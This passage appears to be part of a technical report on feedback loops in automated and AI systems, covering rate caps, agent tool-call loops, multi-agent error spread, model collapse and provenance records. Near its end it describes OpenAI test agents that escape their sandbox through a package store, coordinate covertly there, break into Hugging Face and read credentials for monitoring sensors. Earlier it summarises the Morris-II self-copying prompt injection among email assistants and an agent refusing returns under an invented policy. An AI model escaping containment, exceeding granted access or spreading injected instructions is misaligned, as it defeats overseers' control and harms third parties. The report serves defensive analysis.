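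The retailer should therefore not rely on a filter to protect the customer table. Fixed forms, fixed recipients and data tracking are stronger because they do not depend on recognising the attack. Filters are still useful against accidents, because nobody tries to disguise them. A filter that counted the addresses visible in each email would have stopped the Bee Cheng Hiang mailing, which exposed customers' addresses 1,000 at a time.

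Caps harm ordinary users if they are too low or too rigid. If a sale quadruples the retailer's tickets, its agents will need to send 333 emails an hour, and a cap of 300 will delay 33 of them. The software should queue those emails instead of discarding them, and let a manager raise the cap for the day.

A cap on traffic from the weight store should not affect an AI company's customers, because they need the model's answers and not its weights. A cap on the answers can be fairly low if the company sells text, but Brown and colleagues point out that images, voice and video need far more bandwidth, and a higher cap would let a thief take out more data.

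Any cap low enough to limit theft would delay some urgent messages too long. At 300 emails an hour, warning all 41,800 customers about a dangerous product would take nearly six days. Staff should send that warning through a separate mailing system that the agent cannot use.

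## When does a running system get caught in a loop of its own outputs?

The retailer's cap of 300 emails an hour would limit an email loop without ending it. If the support agent and one customer's automatic reply answer each other once a minute, they add 1,440 tickets a day to the usual 2,000 and never reach the cap. Loops like this can form without retraining, because only the model's input changes.

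### Loop gain and branching

Suppose a disturbance of size *d* enters a loop and each round multiplies it by the loop gain, *g*. After *n* rounds its size is:

*d* × *g*ⁿ

With a gain of 0.5, an error of 80 shrinks to 40, then 20, then 10. With a gain of 1.2, the error doubles about every four rounds. A gain of exactly 1 keeps the error the same size, as in the exchange of automatic emails. The gain can be negative if each round overcorrects the last. A stock-ordering agent might respond to a surplus of 100 coats by ordering 120 too few, and then 144 too many. Its gain is −1.2, and the swings grow because the size of the gain is above 1.

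For messages, the useful quantity is the average number of further messages that each one triggers, *R*. One message leads to *R* others, those lead to *R*², and so on. If *R* is below 1, the average total is:

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

This gives 5 messages at *R* = 0.8, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99, so small changes in *R* have a large effect on the total when *R* is close to 1. If *R* is 1 or more, the total has no finite average, although some chains may still die out by chance.

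An average over all messages can hide a loop. Suppose 2% of customers have an automatic reply switched on. An email from the agent then triggers 0.02 replies on average, which looks harmless. But for those 2%, every email triggers a reply and every reply triggers an email, so *R* is 1. The retailer should therefore calculate *R* separately for each customer or ticket.

### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

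*Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes a loop between two booksellers' programs. Eisen's laboratory wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The gain for a full round was:

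0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

Both prices therefore rose by about 27% a day and doubled in just under three days. Early on, Eisen saw bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at this rate bring it to about $23.7 million, its peak on 18 April. A climb to that peak from an ordinary price of about $135 would have taken 51 days.

Against a competitor with a fixed price, each program would have set its price once and left it there. Profnath undercut its competitor by a fraction of a cent per dollar, which is a common way to be the cheapest seller. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and wanted enough margin to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one. But with profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, prices would keep rising if bordeebook's multiplier was above 1/0.9983, or about 1.0017.

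A price cap in either program would have stopped the spiral. If bordeebook had capped its price at $355, about ten times the price of the cheapest used copy, profnath's program would have settled at 0.9983 × $355 = $354.40, and neither price would have moved again. The cap has to be based on something outside the loop. A rule against charging more than 1.5 times the competitor's price would never have applied, because the ratio between the two prices never went above 1.27.

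Either seller could also have run a daily query on its price log:

```
for each item:
    growth = price today / price 7 days ago
    if growth > 2 and no copies sold in those 7 days:
        stop automatic pricing and alert a person
```

From a steady price of $135, this rule would have raised an alert after three rounds, when the price reached about $275. The sales condition allows for a real rise in demand, such as after an author wins a prize.

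A person had to notice the climbing prices, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) says that profnath did. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. This was 1.27059 times profnath's price, so bordeebook's rule was still running. If profnath had put its old rule back, prices would have started climbing again.

### Agents that reread their own work

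An agent's input at each step usually includes its earlier answers, along with any mistakes in them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether these old mistakes cause new ones. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. They scored each addition separately, so a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn did not count as a new error.

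They then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Larger models handled long histories better, but even those with more than 200 billion parameters did worse when the history contained mistakes.

Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old turns from the history helped the models that do not reason, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Many agents now use reasoning models, so this loop is probably weaker in those agents than in the study's non-reasoning models.

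Repeated actions are still a problem in newer models. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier one, with the same arguments and the same result. In one example, an agent counting groups of online servers searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same one each time, because it never marked that server as visited.

The small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of tasks when it had its full history. Long tasks often exceed what a model can read at once, so the software around the agent summarises older steps. With these summaries, the model looped in 57% of tasks. To find out why, Chen and colleagues compared 300 histories with copies that lacked the record of the latest tool call. The model repeated that call 3% of the time with the record and 49% of the time without it.

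Better records did not stop the loops, though. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call that was still in its history word for word. The loop rate stayed at 52% to 63% even when the summaries listed every earlier action.

Runs with loops took 10.5 more steps on average than runs without them. They also failed more often, at 85% against 68% for Qwen3-8B and 48% against 12% for the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hard task could lead to both loops and failure, so this does not prove that loops cause failure.

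### Errors kept in memory

Some agents save records of finished tasks and look up similar ones later, so an error can return weeks after the original run. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, compared four rules for what to save. Three agents started with a small set of examples and then worked through more than a thousand tasks each:

| What the agent saved | Medical records: correct | Driving: successful | Network attacks: correct |
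|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 17% | 41% | 60% |
| Every run | 13% | 32% | 60% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31% | 37% | 61% |
| Runs that matched the known answer | 39% | 51% | 63% |

Agents that saved every run never did better than agents that saved none. The agents tended to copy the most similar past run, including its errors, and then saved the result as another example. The last row shows what a careful human reviewer might achieve, but a company rarely has the correct answers to check against.

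Other agents save general rules that they infer from past runs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) points out that deleting a bad rule may not get rid of the error. Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly concludes that customers must return shoes within seven days, and refuses several returns. Staff then delete the rule, but the records of those refusals remain. The agent can read them later and infer the same rule again.

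Wang and colleagues found associations between old and new rules that fit this explanation but do not prove it. They propose keeping the records, writing new guidance for each task, and discarding that guidance afterwards. This method had the highest success rate in seven of nine comparisons with other methods. With Llama-4-Scout on simulated household tasks, it succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 42% for an agent that kept only records and 33% for one that kept both records and rules. The method weakens the loop but does not remove it, because an error can still return through the records.

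### Agents that answer one another

When several agents work together, each one's output becomes input for others. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false statement with the first agent in each of six widely used frameworks. In five of them, every agent came to rely on it, including agents whose job was to review the work. In LangGraph, an error that started with the coordinating agent reached all the others, while one that started with an ordinary worker reached 10% of agents on average.

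Their model gives a condition for growth. Let *β* be the chance that a false claim in one agent's message convinces an agent that reads it, and *δ* the chance that a convinced agent drops the claim in the next round. If every agent reads messages from *k* others, the gain while few agents believe the claim is:

*g* = 1 − *δ* + *βk*

For a network in which all agents talk to each other, Xie and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.37 and *δ* at 0.025. If each agent reads three others, *g* is 0.975 + 1.11, or about 2.1, so the number of convinced agents roughly doubles each round at first. Even if every agent dropped the claim after one round (*δ* = 1), *g* would still be 1.11, so better self-correction alone could not stop the spread. The retailer would have to connect fewer agents or make each one harder to convince.

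For less regular networks, the model replaces *k* with the spectral radius, a number that measures how strongly a network feeds back into itself. The spectral radius of a one-way chain of agents is zero because no message returns, so the formula predicts no growth. But an error can still travel from the first agent to the last. If each agent passes on 90% of errors, 59% get through five agents.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, therefore add up the error's effect along every route to the final answer. They treat a second round of discussion as a further set of agents, which turns a loop with a fixed number of rounds into a longer chain. If the matrix *W* describes how strongly each agent passes errors to the next, and the longest route has *L* links, the total effect depends on:

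1 + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ

This sum is always finite, so errors in such a system cannot grow without limit, but its answer can still be wrong. In tests of six workflows, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average when all agents that read the shared input received the same error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one did. The model also helped to trace faults. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, the model correctly identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that picked the agent whose output had changed most.

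Hostile text can spread in the same way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the Morris-II study, which tested email assistants in a closed environment. Some messages caused an assistant to copy their instructions, along with private data, into the emails it wrote. In one configuration, about one in five of those emails compromised another assistant. At that rate, an assistant that writes to four others has an *R* of 0.8, and one that writes to ten has an *R* of 2. After 20 hops, the copied text still worked nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The study did not observe this spread on public email systems.

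### Step and spending budgets

A step budget stops a run after a fixed number of model or tool calls, regardless of progress. Most agent frameworks offer one, but developers don't always use it correctly. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops with no effective limit, across 47 projects. The most common type retried a failed step indefinitely. In one NVIDIA sample project, when the model returned an empty reply, the software added a request for "a real output" and tried again, with no maximum number of attempts.

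Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of the 68 loops could run up large bills. They examined code and did not measure spending, so it is unclear how often such bills occur. Their tool finds only loops visible in the code, so it misses an agent that keeps working without making progress.

A budget has to cover the whole loop, because a limit on turns within one agent's run does not help if an outer loop keeps starting new runs. A limit per agent has the same problem when agents start other agents. If each agent uses its full limit of 50 steps and starts *R* others on average, the branching formula gives an average total of 50/(1 − *R*) steps. That is 250 steps at *R* = 0.8, and it has no finite value at *R* = 1. The retailer should therefore set one budget for each ticket and make every new agent draw on what remains.

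A spending budget is often more useful than a step budget, because later steps cost more. Suppose an agent starts with 4,000 tokens of text, and each failed attempt adds 500 tokens that the model must reread. After *n* attempts, it has read:

4,000*n* + 250*n*(*n* − 1) tokens

100 attempts use 2.9 million tokens, but 1,000 attempts use 254 million, or 88 times as many.

Budgets limit the damage from a growing loop only if growth is slow. A limit of ten rounds would still have let the price of the fly book rise almost elevenfold. Budgets also stop legitimate long work. If the retailer chooses a step limit that 99% of past tickets stayed within, about 20 tickets a day will exceed it, which its staff can handle. A limit of 200 steps would cause a bigger problem for a coding agent that needs 400 to move a database, because the agent would stop with half the tables moved. The software should save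 the agent's progress and ask a person for a larger budget.

### Hop counts

With a hop count, each message carries a number that is one higher than the number on the message that triggered it. At the limit, the software refuses to send anything further. If each message triggers *R* others, the first message and *h* hops produce at most:

1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *R*ʰ

If each message triggers exactly two more (*R* = 2), five hops produce 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 messages. If two is only an average, a single chain can be longer or shorter.

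| Messages triggered by each (*R*) | Average total with no limit | Average total with five hops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5.3 |
| 1 | No finite average | 6 |
| 2 | No finite average | 63 |
| 10 | No finite average | 111,111 |

A hop count works well for chains but poorly when each message goes to many recipients, so it needs to be combined with a limit on recipients. It also depends on every system copying the count into the messages it sends. A customer's out-of-office reply to a retailer, for example, will probably arrive without the count, which will then restart from zero. The retailer can avoid this by keeping the count in its own records, under the customer's address.

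In the first row, the system would have stopped by itself, and the limit removes a quarter of its messages. Some of those messages could be useful, such as the sixth reply in a long exchange about a faulty coat. The retailer can reset the count whenever a person writes, as long as its software can distinguish a person's message from an automatic reply.

### Labels that mark a system's own output

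A provenance label records where a message or claim came from, so a system can ignore its own output. Mail programs can already mark a reply as automatic so that other programs can leave it unanswered. If the software recognises a share *q* of such messages, *R* falls to *R*(1 − *q*). Starting from *R* = 2, recognising 90% of them reduces *R* to 0.2, but recognising 40% reduces it only to 1.2, so the loop still grows.

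Xie and colleagues tested a more detailed version for teams of agents. Their software splits each message into separate claims and records where each came from. It blocks claims that contradict confirmed facts and labels those it cannot confirm. A light mode passes on the unconfirmed claims with their labels, a balanced mode checks those from the most influential agents, and a strict mode checks all of them. The researchers compared these modes with agents that reviewed their own messages, in tests where an attacker had planted a false claim:

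| Defence | Runs with a usable result free of the false claim | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 |
| Labels, light mode | 88% | 21,227 |
| Labels, balanced mode | 91% | 30,844 |
| Labels, strict mode | 93% | 57,610 |

Strict mode used 2.7 times as many tokens as light mode and succeeded five percentage points more often. Success rates were below average against some attacks, and light mode succeeded only 58% of the time against one type of attack on LangGraph. The checks relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and a company's own reference data may cover less.

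Labels need enforcement to be useful. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but removed the blocking, only 3% of runs avoided the false claim, about the same as with no defence.

A system that ignored all its own output would lose much of its useful work, including drafts, plans and notes. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, agents that saved nothing new did worse than those that saved only correct runs. A label should therefore show both who wrote the content and whether someone has checked it.

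### Finding repeated states in logs

The definition of a loop that Chen and colleagues use translates directly into a log query:

```
group tool calls by session, tool, arguments and result
report every group with 4 or more calls
```

This works even if the log stores only hashes of the arguments and results. The software should first remove details that change every time, such as timestamps and ticket numbers, or equivalent results will look different.

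The limit of four is a compromise, because reporting the first repeat would flag many runs that recover without help. OpenHands, a coding agent, classifies a run as stuck when the same action gives the same result four times in a row. The query above doesn't require the calls to be consecutive, so it also catches an agent that alternates between two actions.

Some legitimate work looks like a loop. For example, an agent that checks every minute whether a parcel has arrived will get the same answer until it does. The retailer can exempt such checks and limit how long they run, or have the delivery company's system send a message when the parcel arrives.

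Checking for repeated states detects loops with a gain of exactly 1 but misses growing loops, because their state is different each time. The price of the fly book never repeated during its climb, so the sellers needed a query that compared prices over time.

Training a model to break out of loops worked better than blocking repeated calls in tests by Chen and colleagues. Their blocker refused to run a repeated call and returned the earlier result instead. Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker, and its success rate stayed at 25%. For training, they used each repeated action as a bad example and the agent's first later action that broke the loop as a good one. This cut the share of tasks with loops from 57% to 6% and the average number of steps from 15 to 4.7. The success rate barely changed for this model, but a larger one, Qwen3-32B,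 improved from 38% to 45%.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when a measured quantity passes a limit. If the quantity starts at *d* and grows by a factor of *g* each round, the number of rounds before it trips is:

ln(limit / *d*) / ln *g*

A breaker set at $355 would have stopped the fly book's price from climbing further in the fifth round after it reached $135. Fast loops need a breaker because people cannot react in time. If each message triggers two more and a hop takes ten seconds, the total passes 300 on the eighth hop, after 80 seconds. Slow loops are harder for a breaker to catch. At a gain of 1.01 a day, a quantity takes 70 days to double, so the retailer should also compare current values with those from several months earlier.

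Attempts to correct an error can also form a loop. In Xie and colleagues' system, a rejected message goes back to its author for rewriting, and the new version may be rejected too. After a set number of attempts, a breaker removes claims that are still false and passes on uncertain ones with a warning.

How much legitimate work a breaker stops depends on which quantity it limits. A breaker that halted all email at 300 an hour would shut down the support desk during a busy sale. A limit of ten emails an hour to any one customer would stop the out-of-office loop within about ten minutes without affecting other customers' tickets. It would occasionally delay a reply to a customer with many separate orders, but staff could send that reply themselves.

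After a breaker trips, staff should find the cause before they restart the agent. They should also remove any automatic replies still waiting in the ticket queue, because a single one could start the loop again.

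## What happens when a model learns from its own outputs?

A feedback loop can also run through training, when records of a system's outputs become training data for its next version. One round can take months, so limits on messages or steps will not catch the problem.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied software that sends police where past records show the most crime. Officers find crime only where they go, so a place they rarely visit adds few records, however much crime it has.

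Their model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a ball for every recorded incident, red for A and black for B. Each day works as follows:

1. Draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
2. Send the officer to the area of that colour.
3. If the officer finds an incident there, add another ball of the same colour.

The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. Suppose crime is equally common in both areas, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. In the long run, the share of red balls is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. If the early draws happen to bring it to 80%, the officer may keep spending 80% of the time in area A. Starting with more balls keeps the result closer to the initial share, but that share may be wrong.

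Suppose the officer finds an incident on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for A and B, B supplies 0.11 / 0.21 = 52.4% of new records. That raises B's share of the urn, which sends the officer to B more often. Once B has 90% of the balls, it supplies 90.8% of the new ones. B's share of new records is always above its share of the urn, so the urn keeps drifting towards B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols, although allocating them in proportion to the true incident rates would give B only 52%.

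The drift can be extremely slow if records never expire, because each new record matters less than the one before. At these rates, B's records would have to grow about 30 billion-fold to move from an even split to 90%.

Deleting old records speeds up the drift, because new records then keep their influence. Ensign and colleagues simulated two parts of Oakland, treating estimated rates of drug use as the true rates and giving each record a 1% chance of expiring each day. Over 1,000 simulated days of the urn model, all patrols came to go to one area, which should have received 57% of them.

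Residents' reports weaken the loop because they also come from places without patrols. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, and residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, the model's formula gives that Oakland area 60% of patrols instead of 57%.

The correction is to admit new records less often from places the officer visits more. After finding an incident, the officer draws a second ball and adds the record only if the two colours differ. Here is the effect when B gets 90% of patrols:

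| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patrols | 10% | 90% |
| Visits that find an incident | 10% | 11% |
| Incidents found in 1,000 days | 10 | 99 |
| Share of those records admitted | 90% | 10% |
| Records admitted | 9 | 9.9 |

The admitted records are in the ratio 10 to 11, which matches the true rates, so the contents of the urn move towards that ratio. A police force could apply this filter without changing the prediction software. When Ensign and colleagues tried it in simulations of PredPol, a commercial product, the predictions were still noisy but varied around the correct ratio instead of moving further and further from it.

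Weighting achieves the same result without discarding records. It counts each record as one divided by the probability that an officer was there, so A's 10 incidents count as 100 and B's 99 count as 110. Both methods need a log of how likely the system was to send an officer to each place, which a list of incidents does not contain. Neither method can correct for places that had no chance of a visit, or for officers who overlook some crimes and not others.

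The retailer could create this loop with its own breach detector. If staff review only the sessions the detector flags, then retrain it on the breaches they find, it will never learn from the breaches it missed. To supply the missing evidence, staff could also review some unflagged sessions at random and record the chance of selecting each one.

### How variety disappears

Model collapse is the decline that can follow when each generation of models trains on the outputs of the last. In a simple illustration, each model is a bell curve (Gaussian distribution). The first is fitted to *M* measurements by calculating their mean and variance, and each later curve is fitted the same way to *M* new values drawn from the one before.

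A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one. If the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's mean, each generation therefore multiplies the expected variance by:

1 − 1/*M*

With *M* = 100 the factor is 0.99, and the expected variance halves in about 69 generations.

Statisticians often divide by *M* − 1 instead of *M*, which removes this bias. The expected variance then stays constant, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the variance in every run still shrinks to zero. This happens because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. If a quantity grows by half in one round and falls by half in the next, the two factors average 1, but the quantity ends at 75% of its starting value. A few runs with very large variances keep the average constant while the variance in a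 typical run shrinks. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single run matters more in practice, because a developer can afford only one sequence of large models.

Rare items disappear first. A word that makes up one in 1,000 words has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. If it is absent, a model that copies the sample's frequencies will give it a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. Suresh and colleagues found that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original data. A word that occurred ten times has at least a 63% chance of surviving ten generations, compared with at least about 10% for a word that occurred once.

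### Replacing old data or adding to it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) published the first prominent result on language models in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, and used its continuations of that text to train the next generation. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on real text had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Over the following generations, it rose by 20 to 28 points.

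The later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, and some text that it would never have produced. But when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training set, performance fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that new data replace the old. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. The error on test stories rose when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. Dataset size alone did not explain this, because models trained on equally large sets of purely generated stories still got worse.

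For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, they proved how much difference this makes. With accumulated data, generation *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the total, so its noise adds just 1/*i*² to the squared error. Taking the first generation's error as 1, the totals are:

| Generation | Error if data are replaced | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
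| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | π²/6, or about 1.64 |

A model can lose details even when its average error is limited. In the same study, models that generated faces still got slowly worse when trained on accumulated data, and stopped producing details such as glasses.

### How much human data is enough?

Part of the dispute was over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while another said it wasn't collapse because the error had stopped rising.

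Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the accumulation study, consider total replacement unrealistic because the internet's existing data remains available after a model is trained. They don't expect a catastrophic rise in average error, but they do expect models to lose some rare cases. An average can also hide losses in particular skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found signs that training on accumulated generated data improved a model's stronger mathematical skills and worsened its weaker ones.

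In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic result for regression. Even if only 1% of the training data is model-generated, enlarging the training set may eventually stop improving the model. This is compatible with an upper bound on the error, because a bounded error need not fall to zero.

Turgeman and Tirer's *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives the most precise result so far. It returns to the Gaussian example, but lets data accumulate and adds some real data in each round, without labels to separate it from the generated data. The estimates converge on the truth if and only if the sum of one product per round grows without limit. That product is the real share of the new batch times the batch's share of all data so far.

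Any fixed share of real data, even 1%, meets this condition. Without new real data, the error in the mean never disappears, but its expected square never exceeds twice its initial value. In this simple case, then, accumulation does more than delay collapse, contrary to the argument cited in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025).

The speed of convergence depends heavily on the mixture, with a sharp change at one half:

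| Generated share of new data | Growth in data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About 10¹⁵ times |

At 99%, convergence is therefore useless in practice. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on mixtures of real and generated pictures. Every mixture with some real pictures produced a better model than the first, but when the generated share was large, the improvement eventually stopped. The theory does not predict this stop.

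The minimum for language models is less clear. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) derived a minimum rate of human data for models that assign probabilities to a fixed set of options, such as tokens. They note that an earlier bound could become meaningless when there were very many options.

The web as a whole has probably not reached the halfway point. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026, and that the share had been rising by about eight percentage points a year. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 6% for US government and university domains. These figures cover all pages in a snapshot, old and new. The generated share of new pages, which matters more in Turgeman and Tirer's model, is probably higher.

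### What provenance records add

The retailer could train its next support model on past replies. If the agent writes 90% of them and nobody records which, the retailer is in the second row of the table above. With a provenance record for each reply, it can separate the two kinds:

```
item                     reply to ticket 58213
written by               support-agent, version 2.1
based on                 ticket text, order 88120
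checked by               nobody
chance of a staff reply  2%
```

The simplest use is to train only on replies that staff wrote. In the Gaussian model, the retailer would then need only twice as much data to halve the squared error, instead of 32 times as much. Turgeman and Tirer calculated the benefit for a pool of a million samples by finding how many real samples alone would give the same accuracy. When 90% to 95% of the new data was generated, removing it raised that number about 1,000-fold.

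But staff mostly answer unusual tickets, so training on their replies would give the new model too few examples of ordinary ones. The retailer can use the last field to fix this in the same way as the police correction. If it sends a random 2% of ordinary tickets to staff, it can count each of those replies 50 times and each reply to a ticket that always goes to staff once.

The retailer can also keep the agent's replies but give them less weight in training, which helps with products that staff have rarely dealt with. It can use the version number to remove everything a faulty release wrote, such as refusals based on an invented returns policy. Recording which model wrote each item also shows whether a dataset depends too heavily on one model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are more fragile when their generated data comes from a few sources rather than many.

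Retention rules can undo some of this. If the retailer deletes transcripts after 30 days and trains each new model on what remains, it is replacing its data instead of accumulating it. It should keep a separate set of staff replies for training, with personal details removed, and record when each was written. Replies from before the retailer introduced the agent are especially useful because they can only have come from staff.

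### Text without a label

The retailer's records cannot show who wrote a web page, so developers who collect text from the web have to rely on detectors. Suppose a detector catches 80% of generated pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Filtering would then reduce the share of generated pages from 24% to 6%, but from 90% only to 65%. Under the Gaussian model, even the drop from 90% to 65% would mean that halving the error takes less than three times as much data, instead of 32 times as much.

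The accuracy of real detectors varies by language and type of site. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars, a widely used detector, caught only 15% of generated text in languages other than English. Because they had test data and pages from before 2022, they could correct for such errors when estimating the overall share of pages that are generated, but the correction does not identify which pages those are.

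Because detectors make mistakes, filtering out generated text may also cause the loss of rare material that it is meant to prevent. *Position* (2026), a paper on communities with little written data, warns that filters may remove authentic but uncommon language and leave generated text in.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala and Namburi, 2026) scores a whole collection instead of single pages. It measures the collection's variety of words, its share of rare word sequences and how much its predictability varies. The score ranked collections by how contaminated they were with little loss of accuracy, even for model families the researchers had held out. A developer could use it to reject a supplier's dataset, but not to pick out the generated items.

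A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, can give stronger evidence that a model wrote a text than a detector can. But the model's operator has to add it, and rewriting the text can weaken it, so a missing watermark does not show that a person wrote the text.

### Training on checked outputs

Removing all generated data would remove some that is useful. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the children's stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used as their "real" data. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that carefully selecting generated data can turn a decline into an improvement.

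Checking a model's outputs before training on them helps because the check adds information from outside the loop. Suppose a model writes programs of which 40% are correct, and a set of tests passes 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the incorrect ones. About 93% of the programs that pass will be correct, so the next model learns from better examples than the first model usually produced. If the model checks its own work instead, it may approve its own mistakes.

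Developers need to check model-written training data for overlap with benchmark questions as well as for correctness, because such overlap can inflate a model's test scores. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) looked for ten-word sequences from benchmark questions in web pages that models had rewritten for training. The rewritten text had slightly fewer of these overlaps than the original pages, and in the worst case they affected 0.057% of documents.

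Checking a model's outputs cannot restore rare cases that the model never produces, so the training data still needs fresh material from people. A run can also pass a check of its final answer even if it reached that answer by forbidden means. Training can reinforce the method along with the answer, as OpenAI's training runs showed, so the provenance record should link each training example to the log of how the model produced it.

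## What did the logs show when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about its test agents two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents had formed a feedback loop by leaving notes for one another in a shared package store.

The test was ExploitGym, an academic benchmark built on 898 real software flaws. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to write a working attack on it. OpenAI ran the test with GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. It switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package store to reach the internet, then used exposed credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to break in.

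### Two months of signals

OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None described |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a port sweep (a search for machines and services that accept connections) | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
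| 4–5 July | The package store failed, and staff found that someone had taken control of it | Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 6–7 July | Three attempts to reach outside sites through the rebuilt store failed | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unidentified AI system | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
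| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | Staff began stopping ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies realised that they were investigating the same incident |

On 27 June the monitoring tool worked, and the on-call staff correctly identified the cause. They also found that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other systems. OpenAI doesn't explain why the staff let the run continue. A port sweep is normal in a hacking test, which may have made the alert look harmless.

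The board then became so busy that the store stopped working late on 4 July. Staff investigating the outage found an unauthorised user account and software that let its owner run commands on the store. They fixed the flaw behind this and reported it to the store's developer. On-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or understand its importance. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight.

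OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert on 19 July, but this activity had not contributed to the break-in. The alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's credential store, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

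The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside storage account that the agents had used. The companies made the connection through a few identifiers that appeared in both sets of logs, since neither set had been enough on its own.

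OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The first file that an agent is known to have written to the store is even earlier, dating from 20 April, 82 days before the break-in. Agents needed the store only to download software, so a rule that flagged unexpected writes could have caught it, if the rule ignored the copies that such a store routinely saves of whatever agents download.

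### How the message board grew

On 12 May, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload the file. The next day, other agents found such notes, and over time they added their own. Any agent that looked in the store could now take in another agent's output, even though OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately.

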